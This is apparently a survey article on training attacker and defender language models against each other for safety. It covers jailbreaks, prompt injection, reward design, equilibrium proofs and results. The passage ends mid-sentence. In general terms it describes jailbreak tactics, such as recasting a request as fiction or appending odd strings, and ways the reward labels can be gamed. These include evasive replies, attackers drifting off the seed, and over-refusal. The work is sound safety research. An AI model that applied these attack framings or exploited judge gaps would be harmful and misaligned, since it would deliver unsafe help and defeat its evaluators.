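# Online self-play between attacker and defender language models for safety training

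## Background: attacks, refusals and training against a learning opponent

Online self-play trains a language model to withstand attempts to make it misbehave. One model, the attacker, writes prompts meant to make another model, the defender, fail. A judge scores each exchange, the scores are used to update both models, and the two play again. In some versions, a single model plays both roles. The method is part of safety training, the stage at which developers teach a chat model what to refuse. It also borrows from red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weak points before somebody else does. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the term to US military simulations of the 1960s.

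### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model first learns from a very large body of text how probable each next token is, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It writes by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. At this stage, it continues a request for a poison recipe as it would any other text. Developers add refusals afterwards, usually in two steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers, including refusals, and adjust the network to make those answers more probable. The second is reinforcement learning, which needs prompts but no written answers. The model produces replies, a judge gives each one a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring replies more probable. The judge may be a program, a classifier or another language model.

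Suppose the model writes eight replies to one harmful request: six refusals with a reward of +1 each and two compliant answers with a reward of −1 each. The average reward is 0.5. One common family of algorithms weights each reply by how far its reward is from this average, so training makes each refusal more likely with a weight of 0.5 and each compliant answer less likely with a weight of 1.5. If all eight replies were refusals, every reward would equal the average, and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

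Chasing reward alone can pull a model a long way from ordinary language, so most methods charge it for drifting. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, give both players an objective of this form, to be made as large as possible on average:

R(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

For the defender, x is the prompt, y the reply, R the reward, π the model in training and π_ref a fixed reference copy. The coefficient β sets how strongly π is penalized for moving away from π_ref.

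A model that refuses every request scores perfectly on harmful prompts but is useless. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. Developers guard against it by adding harmless prompts to the training, including some that look dangerous, and rewarding the model for helping with them.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* paper (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists rewording, fictional role-play and indirection among the common methods.

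A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions conflicting with those of its developer or user. Wallace and colleagues call an injection direct when the user types it into the chat, for example to override a rule the developer set. An indirect injection is hidden in material the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool. Indirect injection is mostly a problem for agents, which are models that browse, edit files or send messages on somebody's behalf. Instead of refusing, the model should ignore the planted instruction and finish the job it was given.

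Successful jailbreaks are also easier for a judge to recognise than successful injections. Jailbreaks are meant to elicit seriously unsafe content, which a general classifier can often detect. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) points out that an injection can be meant to produce anything the user did not want, even an answer in the wrong language, so no single grader covers every case.

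The standard measure of failure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks, or of test cases, in which the defender fails. These two rates can differ widely when an attacker gets several tries at each test case and needs only one success. The rate per case then rises with the number of tries, even if the rate per attempt stays low.

### Four ways to arrange the training

Attackers usually start from a seed prompt, a plain request that they then rewrite. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a program that deletes government files. A safety-trained defender refuses this request, but it might comply if an attacker recast the request as a scene in a novel whose hero needs the program to work. What the defender would learn from complying depends on how the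 training is set up.

The oldest method trains the defender alone, on stored attacks. People write disguised requests, the developer saves them, and the defender trains on the list. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from Anthropic, released 38,961 such attacks. Collecting them takes a lot of labour. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) notes that the red-teaming of Meta's Llama 2-Chat involved over 350 people and 14 batches of prompts over several months. The defender learns to refuse the novel trick if it is on the list, but if nobody thought of presenting the same program as a debugging problem, the defender may first encounter that version after release.

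One can also hold the defender fixed and train the attacker. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) did this against a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, using a smaller model to classify replies as offensive or not. The researchers first asked a language model to write questions for the chatbot. Of half a million questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning, with the classifier's verdict as reward, raised that to over 40% in the setting with the weakest penalty on drift. But 78% of the questions in that setting contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had converged on asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it. A stronger penalty gave questions about as difficult and as varied as those of paid human adversaries. In the running example, an attacker that discovers the novel trick can keep writing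 novels, because the trick will always work on a defender that never changes. The attacks help find faults, but the defender is no safer until someone trains it on them.

In a third arrangement, the attacker trains against the current defender, the defender then trains on what the attacker found, and the cycle repeats. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) did this with a population of attackers. MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming), from Ge and colleagues at Meta, followed a month later and used supervised fine-tuning with no reinforcement learning. Both models started from the same 65-billion-parameter model and about 1,700 hand-written harmful prompts. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on its earlier successes, the defender answered them, and two reward models scored each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The attacker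 was then trained on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, and the defender on the answers that scored well on both counts.

After four rounds, the share of unsafe answers on a separate set of harmful prompts had fallen from 31.4% to 4.8%. However, the safety model that graded this test had also selected the training data, and human raters found a smaller fall, from 17.2% to 8.0%. Helpfulness fell by 3 to 4% on one of the two tests and barely changed on the other. The success rate of the attacker's new prompts rose from 29.7% in the first round to 31.9% in the second, so the attacker at first improved faster than the defender. The rate then fell to 20.3% in the third round and 10.2% in the fourth. Ge and colleagues stopped there because too few attacks still worked to supply another round of training. They suggested adding other kinds of attack, or people, to go further.

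In the fourth arrangement both sides learn online, from exchanges the current models have just generated. The attacker turns the seed into a novel, the defender complies, the judge scores the exchange, and both models are updated before the next batch. Soon the novel stops working and the attacker has to try something else, perhaps the debugging story. This is the fullest form of co-training. Papers that apply it to whole language models date from 2025, when Liu and colleagues first released their method and Paulus and colleagues at Meta released theirs. In July 2026 Wallace and colleagues reported an industrial-scale version, in which an attacker trained against many defenders using roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent OpenAI production model.

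Training in rounds and online training differ in degree. MART retrained each model four times, each time on a whole collected dataset. In *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker and defender also take turns, but each turn lasts a single update, so neither faces an opponent more than one update out of date.

### One model or two

"Self-play" in the narrow sense means that one model plays both roles, as in chess programs that practise against themselves. Liu and colleagues use the same network for both, with one set of instructions for attacking and another for defending. This takes no more memory than training a defender alone. Paulus and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues, train two separate networks. OpenAI uses the term more loosely, for training in which the attacker and defenders are different models.

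Paulus and colleagues argue against sharing weights between attacker and defender. They say that sharing entangles the two objectives and that training can slide into degenerate outcomes, such as an attacker that refuses to write attacks. They also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks, given the right prompt, is necessarily unsafe as a defender. This last claim is hard to settle with benchmarks because it concerns what the model could do under some prompt. Liu and colleagues' shared model did become much harder to break on their benchmarks, which at least shows that attack training and defense training need not cancel each other out.

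Using separate models also lets a developer treat the attacker differently from the defender. The ordinary safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 refused to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues used a copy with its refusals removed as the attacker. A developer can also keep the attacker in-house, as OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains, so that the skills trained into it are not released with the defender.

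### Why a moving target, and what could go wrong

The argument for co-training is that stored attacks have two weaknesses. First, any list of them is finite, and Wallace and colleagues argue that a model quickly overfits to the patterns on it, so that it learns to recognise those attacks but stays vulnerable to an adaptive attacker, one that adjusts its attacks to the finished defender. Second, once all eight of the defender's replies to every attack on the list are refusals, further training on the list no longer improves the defender, even if it still has faults elsewhere.

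In a small experiment in MART, Ge and colleagues replaced their attacker with an existing technique that appends a string of odd, ungrammatical text to a harmful request. The technique drew the most harmful answers of any method in the first round, but it was much less effective after one round of safety training. The defender trained on it improved only modestly against harmful prompts in normal language, apparently because it had learned to spot the strings.

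Liu and colleagues more directly compare a 14-billion-parameter model trained on stored attacks with the same model trained by self-play, both with some extra practice in ordinary conversation. On disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of such prompts, the original model failed 74.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% after training on stored attacks and 37.2% after self-play. The two methods had similar failure rates on DAN, another set of jailbreak prompts (10.4% and 10.6%), and on the undisguised requests of the HarmBench test (about 1% for both). WildJailbreak also supplied the seed prompts for self-play, so the test where self-play had the advantage was not entirely new to the model. A cleaner test would use a held-out attacker, which is a model, method or person that the defender never faced in training.

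Improvement against the training partner is easier to show but less informative. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which applies co-training to agents, compares copies of each model saved at different points in training (checkpoints). The attacker's success rate against the original defender rose from 55.81% before co-training to 92.59% after it. Against the final defender, the final attacker's rate was 49.82%. Both models had clearly learned a good deal, but the defender still failed about half the time against the attacker it had trained with.

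One concern with this approach is diversity collapse, in which the attacker narrows to a few kinds of attack, as with the invisible questions of 2022. Beutel and colleagues attribute it to reinforcement learning itself, which rewards an attacker for repeating whatever worked. Yu and colleagues describe the same narrowing in co-training, even though a defender that learns should reduce it by stopping repeated attacks from earning reward. Wallace and colleagues often saw it when they trained against only one defender.

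The other worry is cycling, in which the players return to earlier strategies without lasting improvement. For example, the defender may learn to refuse harmful requests framed as novel-writing, so the attacker switches to framing them as debugging. As the defender adapts, it gets worse at refusing the novel-writing requests, and the attacker returns to those. Each checkpoint beats the opponent it was trained against, but the final defender may be no safer than the first. This can happen when strategies are non-transitive, meaning that they have no overall ranking because, for instance, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The hope is that play instead settles near a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

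Yu and colleagues call the defender's half of this problem adversarial forgetting, and they think it and the attacker's narrowing make each other worse. A narrow attacker trains a narrow defender, whose weaknesses then lead the attacker back to the same few kinds of attack.

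## The attacker–defender game and what its equilibrium guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove in a few lines that if play settled at a Nash equilibrium, the defender would be safe against every prompt, including those it never saw in training. The strength of this guarantee depends on how the judge scores replies, whether the defender randomizes its answers, and what the attacker can write.

### The game and its theorem

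Liu and colleagues call their method Self-RedTeam. In the game behind it, the judge gives each prompt x and reply y a score r(x, y) between −1 and 1. The defender D tries to raise the average score and the attacker A tries to lower it:

min_A max_D V(A, D)

Here V(A, D) is the average of r(x, y) when x comes from A and y from D. The game is zero-sum because the attacker's payoff is −r. An unsafe reply scores −1, and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. The proof also assumes that a plain refusal scores 0 because it is safe but low-quality. Liu and colleagues consider this realistic because most reward models used in safety training grade helpfulness as well as harm.

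A pair (A*, D*) is a Nash equilibrium if, for every other attacker A and defender D,

V(A*, D) ≤ V(A*, D*) ≤ V(A, D*)

The left-hand inequality means that no other defender does better against A*, and the right-hand inequality means that no other attacker does better against D*. The middle quantity is the value of the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the minimax theorem ensures that a zero-sum game has a well-defined value.

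Theorem 1 of the Self-RedTeam paper states that, at a Nash equilibrium between attacker A* and defender D*, the defender's reply to any prompt scores at least 0 and is therefore safe. The proof first shows that the defender's equilibrium score, V(A*, D*), is at least 0. This holds because a defender that refuses everything scores 0 against any attacker, and no defender does better than D* against A*.

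The attacker could also pick a single prompt x and send nothing else. If D* averaged less than V(A*, D*) on x, the attacker would gain by switching, and the pair would not be an equilibrium. So D* averages at least V(A*, D*) on x, and hence at least 0. This holds for every x, even a prompt that A* never sends. In the running example, a defender that always wrote the file-deleting program for the novelist could not be at equilibrium, because the attacker could send that request every time.

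Real training stops somewhere short of an exact equilibrium. Suppose that neither player can gain more than ε by changing alone, which is the definition of an ε-Nash equilibrium in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Both steps of the proof still work, but each now loses ε:

V(A*, D*) ≥ 0 − ε

average score on x ≥ V(A*, D*) − ε ≥ −2ε

If ε is 0.05, for example, no prompt can bring the defender's average score below −0.1.

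### What an average score allows

An average score of 0 still allows half of the defender's replies to be unsafe. A defender that gives an excellent safe answer half the time (+1) and an unsafe one the other half (−1) averages 0. If a share p of the replies to some prompt are unsafe, the average score is at most (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, so an average of at least 0 only requires p ≤ ½. At an approximate equilibrium, the limit is ½ + ε.

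Appendix B of the Self-RedTeam paper avoids the problem by assuming that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt. The score is then either −1 or at least 0, so a score of at least 0 means that the reply is safe. The approximate version also guarantees a safe reply if ε is below one half, because −2ε is then above −1, the score for an unsafe reply. But in the game defined in the main text, the defender samples its replies at random, as language models usually do and as Self-RedTeam does in training. For such a defender, the proof only bounds the average score.

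However, the defender cannot be unsafe half the time on the prompts that the equilibrium attacker, A*, actually sends. Replacing an unsafe reply with a refusal raises the defender's score from −1 to 0, so if a share p of its replies to A*'s prompts are unsafe, it can gain at least p by replacing them all. At an exact equilibrium, the defender can gain nothing by changing its replies, so p must be 0. At an approximate equilibrium, it can gain at most ε, so p is at most ε.

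The weakness is confined to prompts that the attacker does not send. For example, in a game with only two prompts, the attacker might always send the first, for which refusal is the best possible reply, so the value of the game is 0. On the second, the defender gives an excellent reply half the time and an unsafe one the other half. The attacker gains nothing by switching to the second prompt, because the average reward there is also 0, and the defender gains nothing by improving its replies to a prompt it never receives. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet a user who sends the second prompt has an even chance of getting an unsafe reply.

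A harsher penalty would narrow the gap. If an unsafe reply scored −9 instead of −1, with everything else unchanged, an average of 0 would allow at most one unsafe reply in ten.

The two kinds of prompt also require different evidence. Liu and colleagues report that the defender's rate of harmless replies to the prompts it met in training settled near 100%, and they take this as a sign that training approached the safe region. On WildJailbreak, however, their 14-billion-parameter model failed more than a third of the time. The model always gave its most probable reply in the safety tests, so each prompt had one fixed response, as in Appendix B. An attacker could have won every time by switching to any prompt on which the model failed, so the defender, at least as tested, was not at an equilibrium of the game in Theorem 1.

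### A stricter equilibrium

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) close the gap by requiring a stronger kind of equilibrium. They object that Liu and colleagues guarantee safety only on average, which is not enough where a single violation matters. They also argue that real attacks are sequential and asymmetric, since the attacker moves first and the defender responds to what it sees.

Their alternative is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A subgame is the rest of the game after some move, in this case after the attacker sends a particular prompt. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender gives the best possible reply to every prompt, even those the attacker would never send, and the attacker chooses its prompts knowing how the defender will reply. The two-prompt example does not meet this condition because the defender could reply better to the second prompt.

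Wen and colleagues assume that every prompt has a refusal or other safe fallback that scores at least 0. The highest score that any reply to a prompt x can get, M(x), is therefore also at least 0. A defender can average M(x) by always giving a top-scoring reply, and any chance of a worse reply would lower that average. An optimal defender therefore gives only replies that score M(x). Since M(x) is at least 0, all of these replies are safe.

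The table compares the two kinds of equilibrium, using the scores from Theorem 1. Each entry is the largest possible share of unsafe replies.

| Condition | On the attacker's own prompts, on average | On any single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Nash equilibrium | 0 | ½ |
| Neither player can gain more than ε | ε | ½ + ε |
| Replies within ε of the best average score on every prompt | ε | ε |

Wen and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion than Liu and colleagues, but they start from a stronger premise, that the defender replies optimally to every prompt. If a safe reply is always available, such a defender is safe almost by definition, and the proof doesn't involve the attacker. Liu and colleagues assume less about the defender and instead rely on the attacker being free to switch to any prompt the defender handles badly.

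MAGIC's training cannot enforce the condition on every prompt either. Wen and colleagues call finding an exact equilibrium generally intractable for large language models, and approximate one by freezing one player while updating the other. The defender trains only on prompts the attacker writes, so its replies to other prompts depend on how well that training generalises.

Subgame perfection is also useful in conversations with several turns. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) gives the example of a defender that redirects a dangerous question towards a fictional character. The redirection is safe on its own, but the attacker can then ask how the character would explain the same thing. A subgame-perfect defender has to consider how the conversation could continue before choosing each reply, so it would account for this follow-up, which a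 defender that scores each reply in isolation would miss.

### What the proof takes for granted

In Theorem 1, "safe" means safe according to the judge, so a judge that labels a harmful answer harmless undermines the guarantee. The theorem also describes an equilibrium without showing that training reaches one. Liu and colleagues say in Appendix B.1 that it is "not a guarantee of convergence".

An equilibrium between a single attacker network and a single defender network may not exist. *DUEL* (2026), which trains two models against each other on questions about images, proves that its zero-sum game has an equilibrium if the networks' weights stay within fixed bounds and the payoff varies continuously with them. But this equilibrium is in mixed strategies, so each player may have to choose at random among several networks, whereas a developer normally trains and releases only one.

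The proof also assumes that the attacker can switch to any prompt. An actual attacker can only write what its network can produce, and most methods require it to preserve the meaning of the seed prompt. The guarantee does not cover prompts that the attacker cannot or may not write. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, AdvGame. Its penalty on drift keeps the attacker close to readable text, so they aim only for robustness to natural-language attacks.

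Another mismatch is that Self-RedTeam's actual rewards include terms for following a format and for keeping the seed's intent, which are not zero-sum. In Appendix B.1, Liu and colleagues propose treating these terms as constraints. Both players must follow the format, the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. Within these constraints the game is still zero-sum, and they say that Theorem 1 applies "verbatim".

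This argument has a gap because the constraints exclude both alternatives that the proof relies on. A defender that refuses everything also refuses harmless requests, and an attacker that sends a single harmful prompt no longer writes harmless ones. Replacing them with a defender that refuses only harmful prompts and an attacker that changes its prompt for only one harmful seed repairs the argument. The guarantee then covers every harmful prompt that is a permitted rewriting of some seed. However, the repaired proof needs a defender that can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the attacker disguises its prompts to make that difficult.

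In practice, Self-RedTeam adds or subtracts reward instead of imposing hard constraints. Liu and colleagues argue that the constrained game is the limit as these penalties grow without bound, and that large finite penalties give a bounded error. This means that some ε exists for the −2ε bound, but its size is unknown.

### When one network plays both roles

Self-RedTeam uses one network for both players, so an update to the weights can change both at once. This makes it unclear what it means for one player to change alone.

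One answer is to compare whole networks instead of roles. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes symmetric zero-sum games as functions that evaluate pairs of agents. For a game with unequal roles, *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (2017) describes a standard construction in which chance decides who plays which role, so each player must know both, as a good chess player must know how to play white and black. A network W is then at equilibrium if no rival network can beat it on average over the two roles.

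Theorem 1 still holds after this change, and its proof is shorter. W averages 0 against a copy of itself. A rival that always sends the prompt x when attacking and always refuses when defending scores 0 as defender and the negative of W's average score on x as attacker. If that average were below 0, the rival would beat W, which cannot happen at equilibrium. So W must average at least 0 on x.

The argument only works if such a rival exists, so one network must be able to refuse everything under the defender's instructions and still attack under the attacker's. If refusing in one role always spread to the other, the rival would refuse to write attacks, and the comparison would show only that W is safe when nobody attacks it. Attackers that refuse to attack, which worry Paulus and colleagues, are therefore a problem for the theory as well as for training.

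Self-RedTeam's updates point towards an equilibrium of this kind. A frozen copy of the network generates each batch of games, and the update adds the changes that would help a new copy as attacker to those that would help it as defender. But training can stop wherever no small change in the weights helps overall, which may happen because the changes that help the attacker and the defender push the same weights in opposite directions and cancel out. The theorem also requires that even a drastic change, such as refusing everything, would not help.

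Wen and colleagues say that sharing weights inevitably produces conflicts of this kind, which is one reason they train two models. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that the learning signal cancels exactly in an extreme case, where the same output is scored in both roles, with rewards r and −r, and all of these rewards are compared with one common average. The result does not cover methods that normalise the two roles separately, as Self-RedTeam does. Liu and colleagues found separate normalisation critical for letting one model learn from opposite rewards.

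### Dropping the zero-sum assumption

Paulus and colleagues reject the zero-sum game because they think the attacker and defender do not have exactly opposite goals. If a prompt makes the defender produce gibberish, the defender has failed, so a zero-sum game counts this as a success for the attacker, even though no real attacker wants gibberish. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, so training would fail to get close to the equilibrium and the resulting defender would not be robust.

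AdvGame instead swaps the rewards for harmful and harmless requests. On a harmless seed, the judge rewards the defender for complying and the attacker for getting it to deflect, which means offering safe, related information instead of what the user asked for. On a harmful seed, the judge rewards the defender for deflecting and the attacker for getting it to comply. The attacker therefore has to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful. Gibberish earns the attacker nothing because it is neither compliance nor deflection.

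The experiments do not isolate the effect of this choice, because even the version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam has both swapped rewards and separate models instead of shared weights. Both methods use numerical scores from the judge. With Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, this version of AdvGame had a failure rate of 22.3% on WildJailbreak, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. The differences were smaller on HarmBench (14.9% against 16.8%) and DAN (31.7% against 36.3%). Paulus and colleagues' preferred version, which also has the judge compare pairs of replies and generates its training data with a running average of each model, had failure rates of 8.5% on WildJailbreak, 4.7% on HarmBench and 10.3% on DAN.

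Without the zero-sum assumption, the proof of Theorem 1 no longer applies as written, because an attacker's gain need not be the defender's loss. Paulus and colleagues characterise their equilibrium differently, using the penalty for drifting from a reference model. They treat each player as a table with a separate set of probabilities for every input, ignoring the limits of a real network. The penalty then gives each player a single best strategy, so there is exactly one Nash equilibrium. The defender's part of it is

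π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This defender can still be unsafe, because any reply that the reference model might give keeps some probability. Suppose that the reference model complies with a harmful prompt 90% of the time and refuses otherwise, that compliance scores −1 and refusal 0, and that β is 0.1, the value AdvGame uses. The odds of compliance then shrink by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which leaves a probability of roughly 0.04%. The guarantee becomes a small number instead of zero, and its size depends on the judge's scores and the reference model.

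The attacker does not appear in this formula. Paulus and colleagues observe that the defender's problem separates into one problem per prompt, whose solution does not depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt. The exception is when the same wording could come from a harmful or a harmless seed. A question about disabling a burglar alarm might come from a burglar or a householder, and the defender sees only the question. The best reply then depends on how often each kind of seed leads to that question, and therefore on the attacker.

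Liu and colleagues say that fixing either player "nullifies the safety guarantee". But if a defender could learn the best reply to every prompt separately, a fixed attacker would do just as well as a learning one, provided that the attacker sent every prompt often enough and no wording was ambiguous. No training run can cover every prompt, so a learning attacker is useful mainly because it finds the prompts on which the defender most needs practice. When Paulus and colleagues trained their attacker only to produce the right format and not to get better at attacking, the defender's failure rate rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak, but only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench.

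## How one round of training works

In Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam, each round starts with a batch of seed prompts and ends with an update to the shared network. A frozen copy of the network writes the attacks and answers them, a judge labels the exchanges, and the labels determine each role's reward. Other methods keep most of this sequence but change the judge, the order of the updates or the number of networks.

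### From seed prompt to labels

The seeds from WildJailbreak include both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. For example, they might include a request for a program that reads public government files alongside the request for one that deletes government files. Liu and colleagues used 26,000 seeds, half of them harmful. The attacker rewrote half of each kind to disguise them before they went to the defender, which received the other half unchanged.

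The attacker's instructions depend on the seed. If the seed is harmful, the attacker has to disguise the request while keeping its intent, as in the novel example. If the seed is harmless, the attacker has to write a harmless prompt that looks like an attack. Without these harmless prompts, the defender could learn that everything from the attacker is harmful and refuse it all.

Both roles reason in private before they act. The network writes its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, and only the answer reaches the opponent and the judge. The attacker can plan a disguise without revealing it, and the defender can work out the real request behind a prompt before it replies. How much this helps depends on the model. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B without private reasoning, it answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests, compared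 with 85.2% when trained with reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B answered 95.2% without reasoning and 94.0% with it.

The defender receives the attacker's prompt but not the seed it was generated from. After the defender replies, WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, assigns three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

### The reward for every outcome

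The labels determine two rewards. The defender gains r_harm if its reply is harmless and loses the same amount if it is harmful. It also gains r_refusal if it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and loses r_refusal otherwise. The attacker's game reward is the negative of the defender's. With both weights set to 1, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Label of the prompt | Label of the reply | Refusal? | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
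|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | Yes | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless | No | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | No | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless | No | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | No | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | Yes | −2 | +2 |

A defender that refuses everything earns +2 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, which averages +1 per prompt if the two are equally common. A defender that refuses only the harmful prompts and answers the others safely earns +2 on every prompt.

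This comparison assumes that the defender can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose instead that it can only estimate that a prompt is harmful with probability q, and that a full answer to a harmful prompt would be harmful. Refusing then earns 2q on average and answering in full earns 2 − 4q, so refusing is better when q is above one third. A harmless reply that neither refuses nor helps earns 0 on a harmful prompt and +2 on a harmless one, an average of 2 − 2q, because none of the three labels records whether a reply was useful. This evasive reply earns more than either alternative when q is between zero and one half, and refusing earns the most when q is above one half.

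The table also casts doubt on the interpretation of Theorem 1, the equilibrium result that treats any score of 0 or more as safe, because two kinds of harmful reply score exactly 0. One is a refusal that still contains harmful material, and the other is a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge labels harmless. The second is more worrying because a good disguise may fool the judge as well as the defender. If the judge labels the novel request harmless and the defender writes a working program for deleting government files, the defender scores 0, the same as if it had refused.

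Giving more weight to harm than to refusal would remove the problem. For example, if r_harm were 2 and r_refusal were 1, harmful replies would score −1 or −3 and harmless ones +1 or +3, so the sign would show whether a reply was harmful. Liu and colleagues give the weights only as symbols, so it is unclear whether this was true of their runs.

The reward has two more terms. Each player gains r_format if its output splits cleanly into reasoning and answer, and loses r_format otherwise. The attacker also gains r_revision if the judge gives its rewrite the same label as the seed, harmful or harmless, and loses r_revision otherwise. This second term keeps the mix of prompts balanced, because an attacker that turned every harmless seed into a harmful request would teach the defender to refuse more.

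The weight on r_revision also matters. If every weight is 1, an attacker that faithfully rewrites a harmless seed and gets a refusal earns 0 from the game and +1 for faithfulness. If it turns the seed into a harmful request and the defender complies, it earns +2 from the game and −1 for unfaithfulness, which also totals +1. With a smaller faithfulness weight, the attacker would earn more by making the seed harmful whenever the defender complied. The term checks only the label, so an attacker that swapped one harmful topic for another would keep its reward, even though its instructions tell it to stay on the seed's topic.

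### From rewards to new weights

Training needs to know which tokens to make more probable and by how much. Liu and colleagues use REINFORCE++, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs no second network to predict rewards. For the token at position t in an output of T tokens, the algorithm computes

A_t = R − β · Σ log [ π(y_i) / π_ref(y_i) ], summed over i = t, …, T

Here R is the player's total reward, and π(y_i) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to token y_i, given the tokens before it. The reference π_ref is the model at the start of training. The sum penalizes each token for the drift from the reference between that token and the end of the output. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01, so the penalty is small. An output that is 22,000 times as probable as it was under the starting model loses only about 0.1 from its reward.

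The algorithm then subtracts the average of these values and divides by their standard deviation, separately for each role. To see why the separation matters, suppose the attacker rewrites ten harmful seeds and the defender refuses nine times and complies once. With unit weights and outputs of equal length, the defender's game rewards are +2 nine times and −2 once, and the attacker's have the opposite signs.

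The defender's rewards average 1.6. Measured against that average and scaled, each refusal counts about +0.33 and the failure −3, so the defender learns most from the one attack that worked. The attacker's success likewise counts +3 when measured against the attacker's own average. If both roles shared one average, it would be 0 however well either side played, and after the same scaling each refusal would count +1 and the failure −1.

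Liu and colleagues limit how far one batch can move the network. If Â_t is the normalised value for a token and ρ_t is the token's probability under the updated network divided by its probability under the frozen copy, the token contributes

min( ρ_t · Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â_t )

where "clip" holds ρ_t between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, for example, the training would gain nothing by making a successful token more than 1.2 times as probable as before. The update increases the total of these contributions over both roles. A run lasts 300 steps. The attacker and defender then swap nothing and reset nothing, and the next batch simply begins with a new frozen copy.

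The game does not reward good conversation, so Liu and colleagues added supervised fine-tuning. They took 15,000 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak and 15,000 from HelpSteer3, a general collection of user requests, and had the original model answer them. They then had it write reasoning that might have led to each answer, so that the examples matched the game's format. A filter removed harmful answers and mistaken refusals, which made up less than 3% of the set. Each update combines the changes from these examples with those from the game.

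After self-play alone, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 33.4% to 20.7% on AlpacaEval 2, which automatically compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. With supervised examples added, the score was 34.9%. Training only the defender, without supervised examples, caused a similar fall to 22.9%, so self-play itself was probably not the cause. The examples helped less on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about things like length and format. That score fell from 74.3% to 65.8% after self-play alone and was 68.4% with the examples. The examples also weakened this model's defence, raising its failure rate on WildJailbreak from 31.8% to 48.9%.

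### Other ways to run the round

AdvGame, from Paulus and colleagues, uses two networks and a judge that compares outputs instead of scoring them. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGRPO, a Microsoft method that trains two networks in turns. MAGIC, from Wen and colleagues, also trains two networks in turns. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes Safety Self-Play, which uses a single network and has it practise again on past failures.

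| Method | Networks | What the judge supplies | Who learns when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One, shared | Three yes-or-no labels | Both roles at every step |
| AdvGame | Two | The better of two outputs | Both networks at every step |
| AdvGRPO | Two | Several scores from 0 to 1 | One network at a time, for several steps |
| MAGIC | Two | A reward for each player | One network at a time |
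| Safety Self-Play | One, shared | A harm score from 1 to 5 | Both roles, with replay of past failures |

#### AdvGame: comparing pairs

In AdvGame, the attacker produces two rewrites of each seed, and the defender writes two replies to each rewrite. A judge language model first picks the better reply in each pair, which is the more compliant one for a harmless seed and the better deflection for a harmful one. The judge then compares the two winning replies and picks the rewrite that did more to fool the defender. An attack therefore has to work against the better of the defender's two replies. A rewrite that changes the seed's meaning always loses to one that preserves it, and if both change it, the judge picks one at random.

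The judge compares the replies with the plain seed, which the dataset already labels as harmful or harmless. Disguising a harmful request therefore cannot make it count as harmless, though it can in Self-RedTeam. The disguise can still cause errors in the check on whether the rewrite preserves the seed's meaning.

Paulus and colleagues prefer comparisons because language models are poor at giving consistent numerical scores, especially for safety, where there is often no agreed correct answer to calibrate them against. They expect comparisons to be harder for the players to exploit as well. Each network learns from the winner and loser of a comparison through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the following quantity as small as possible:

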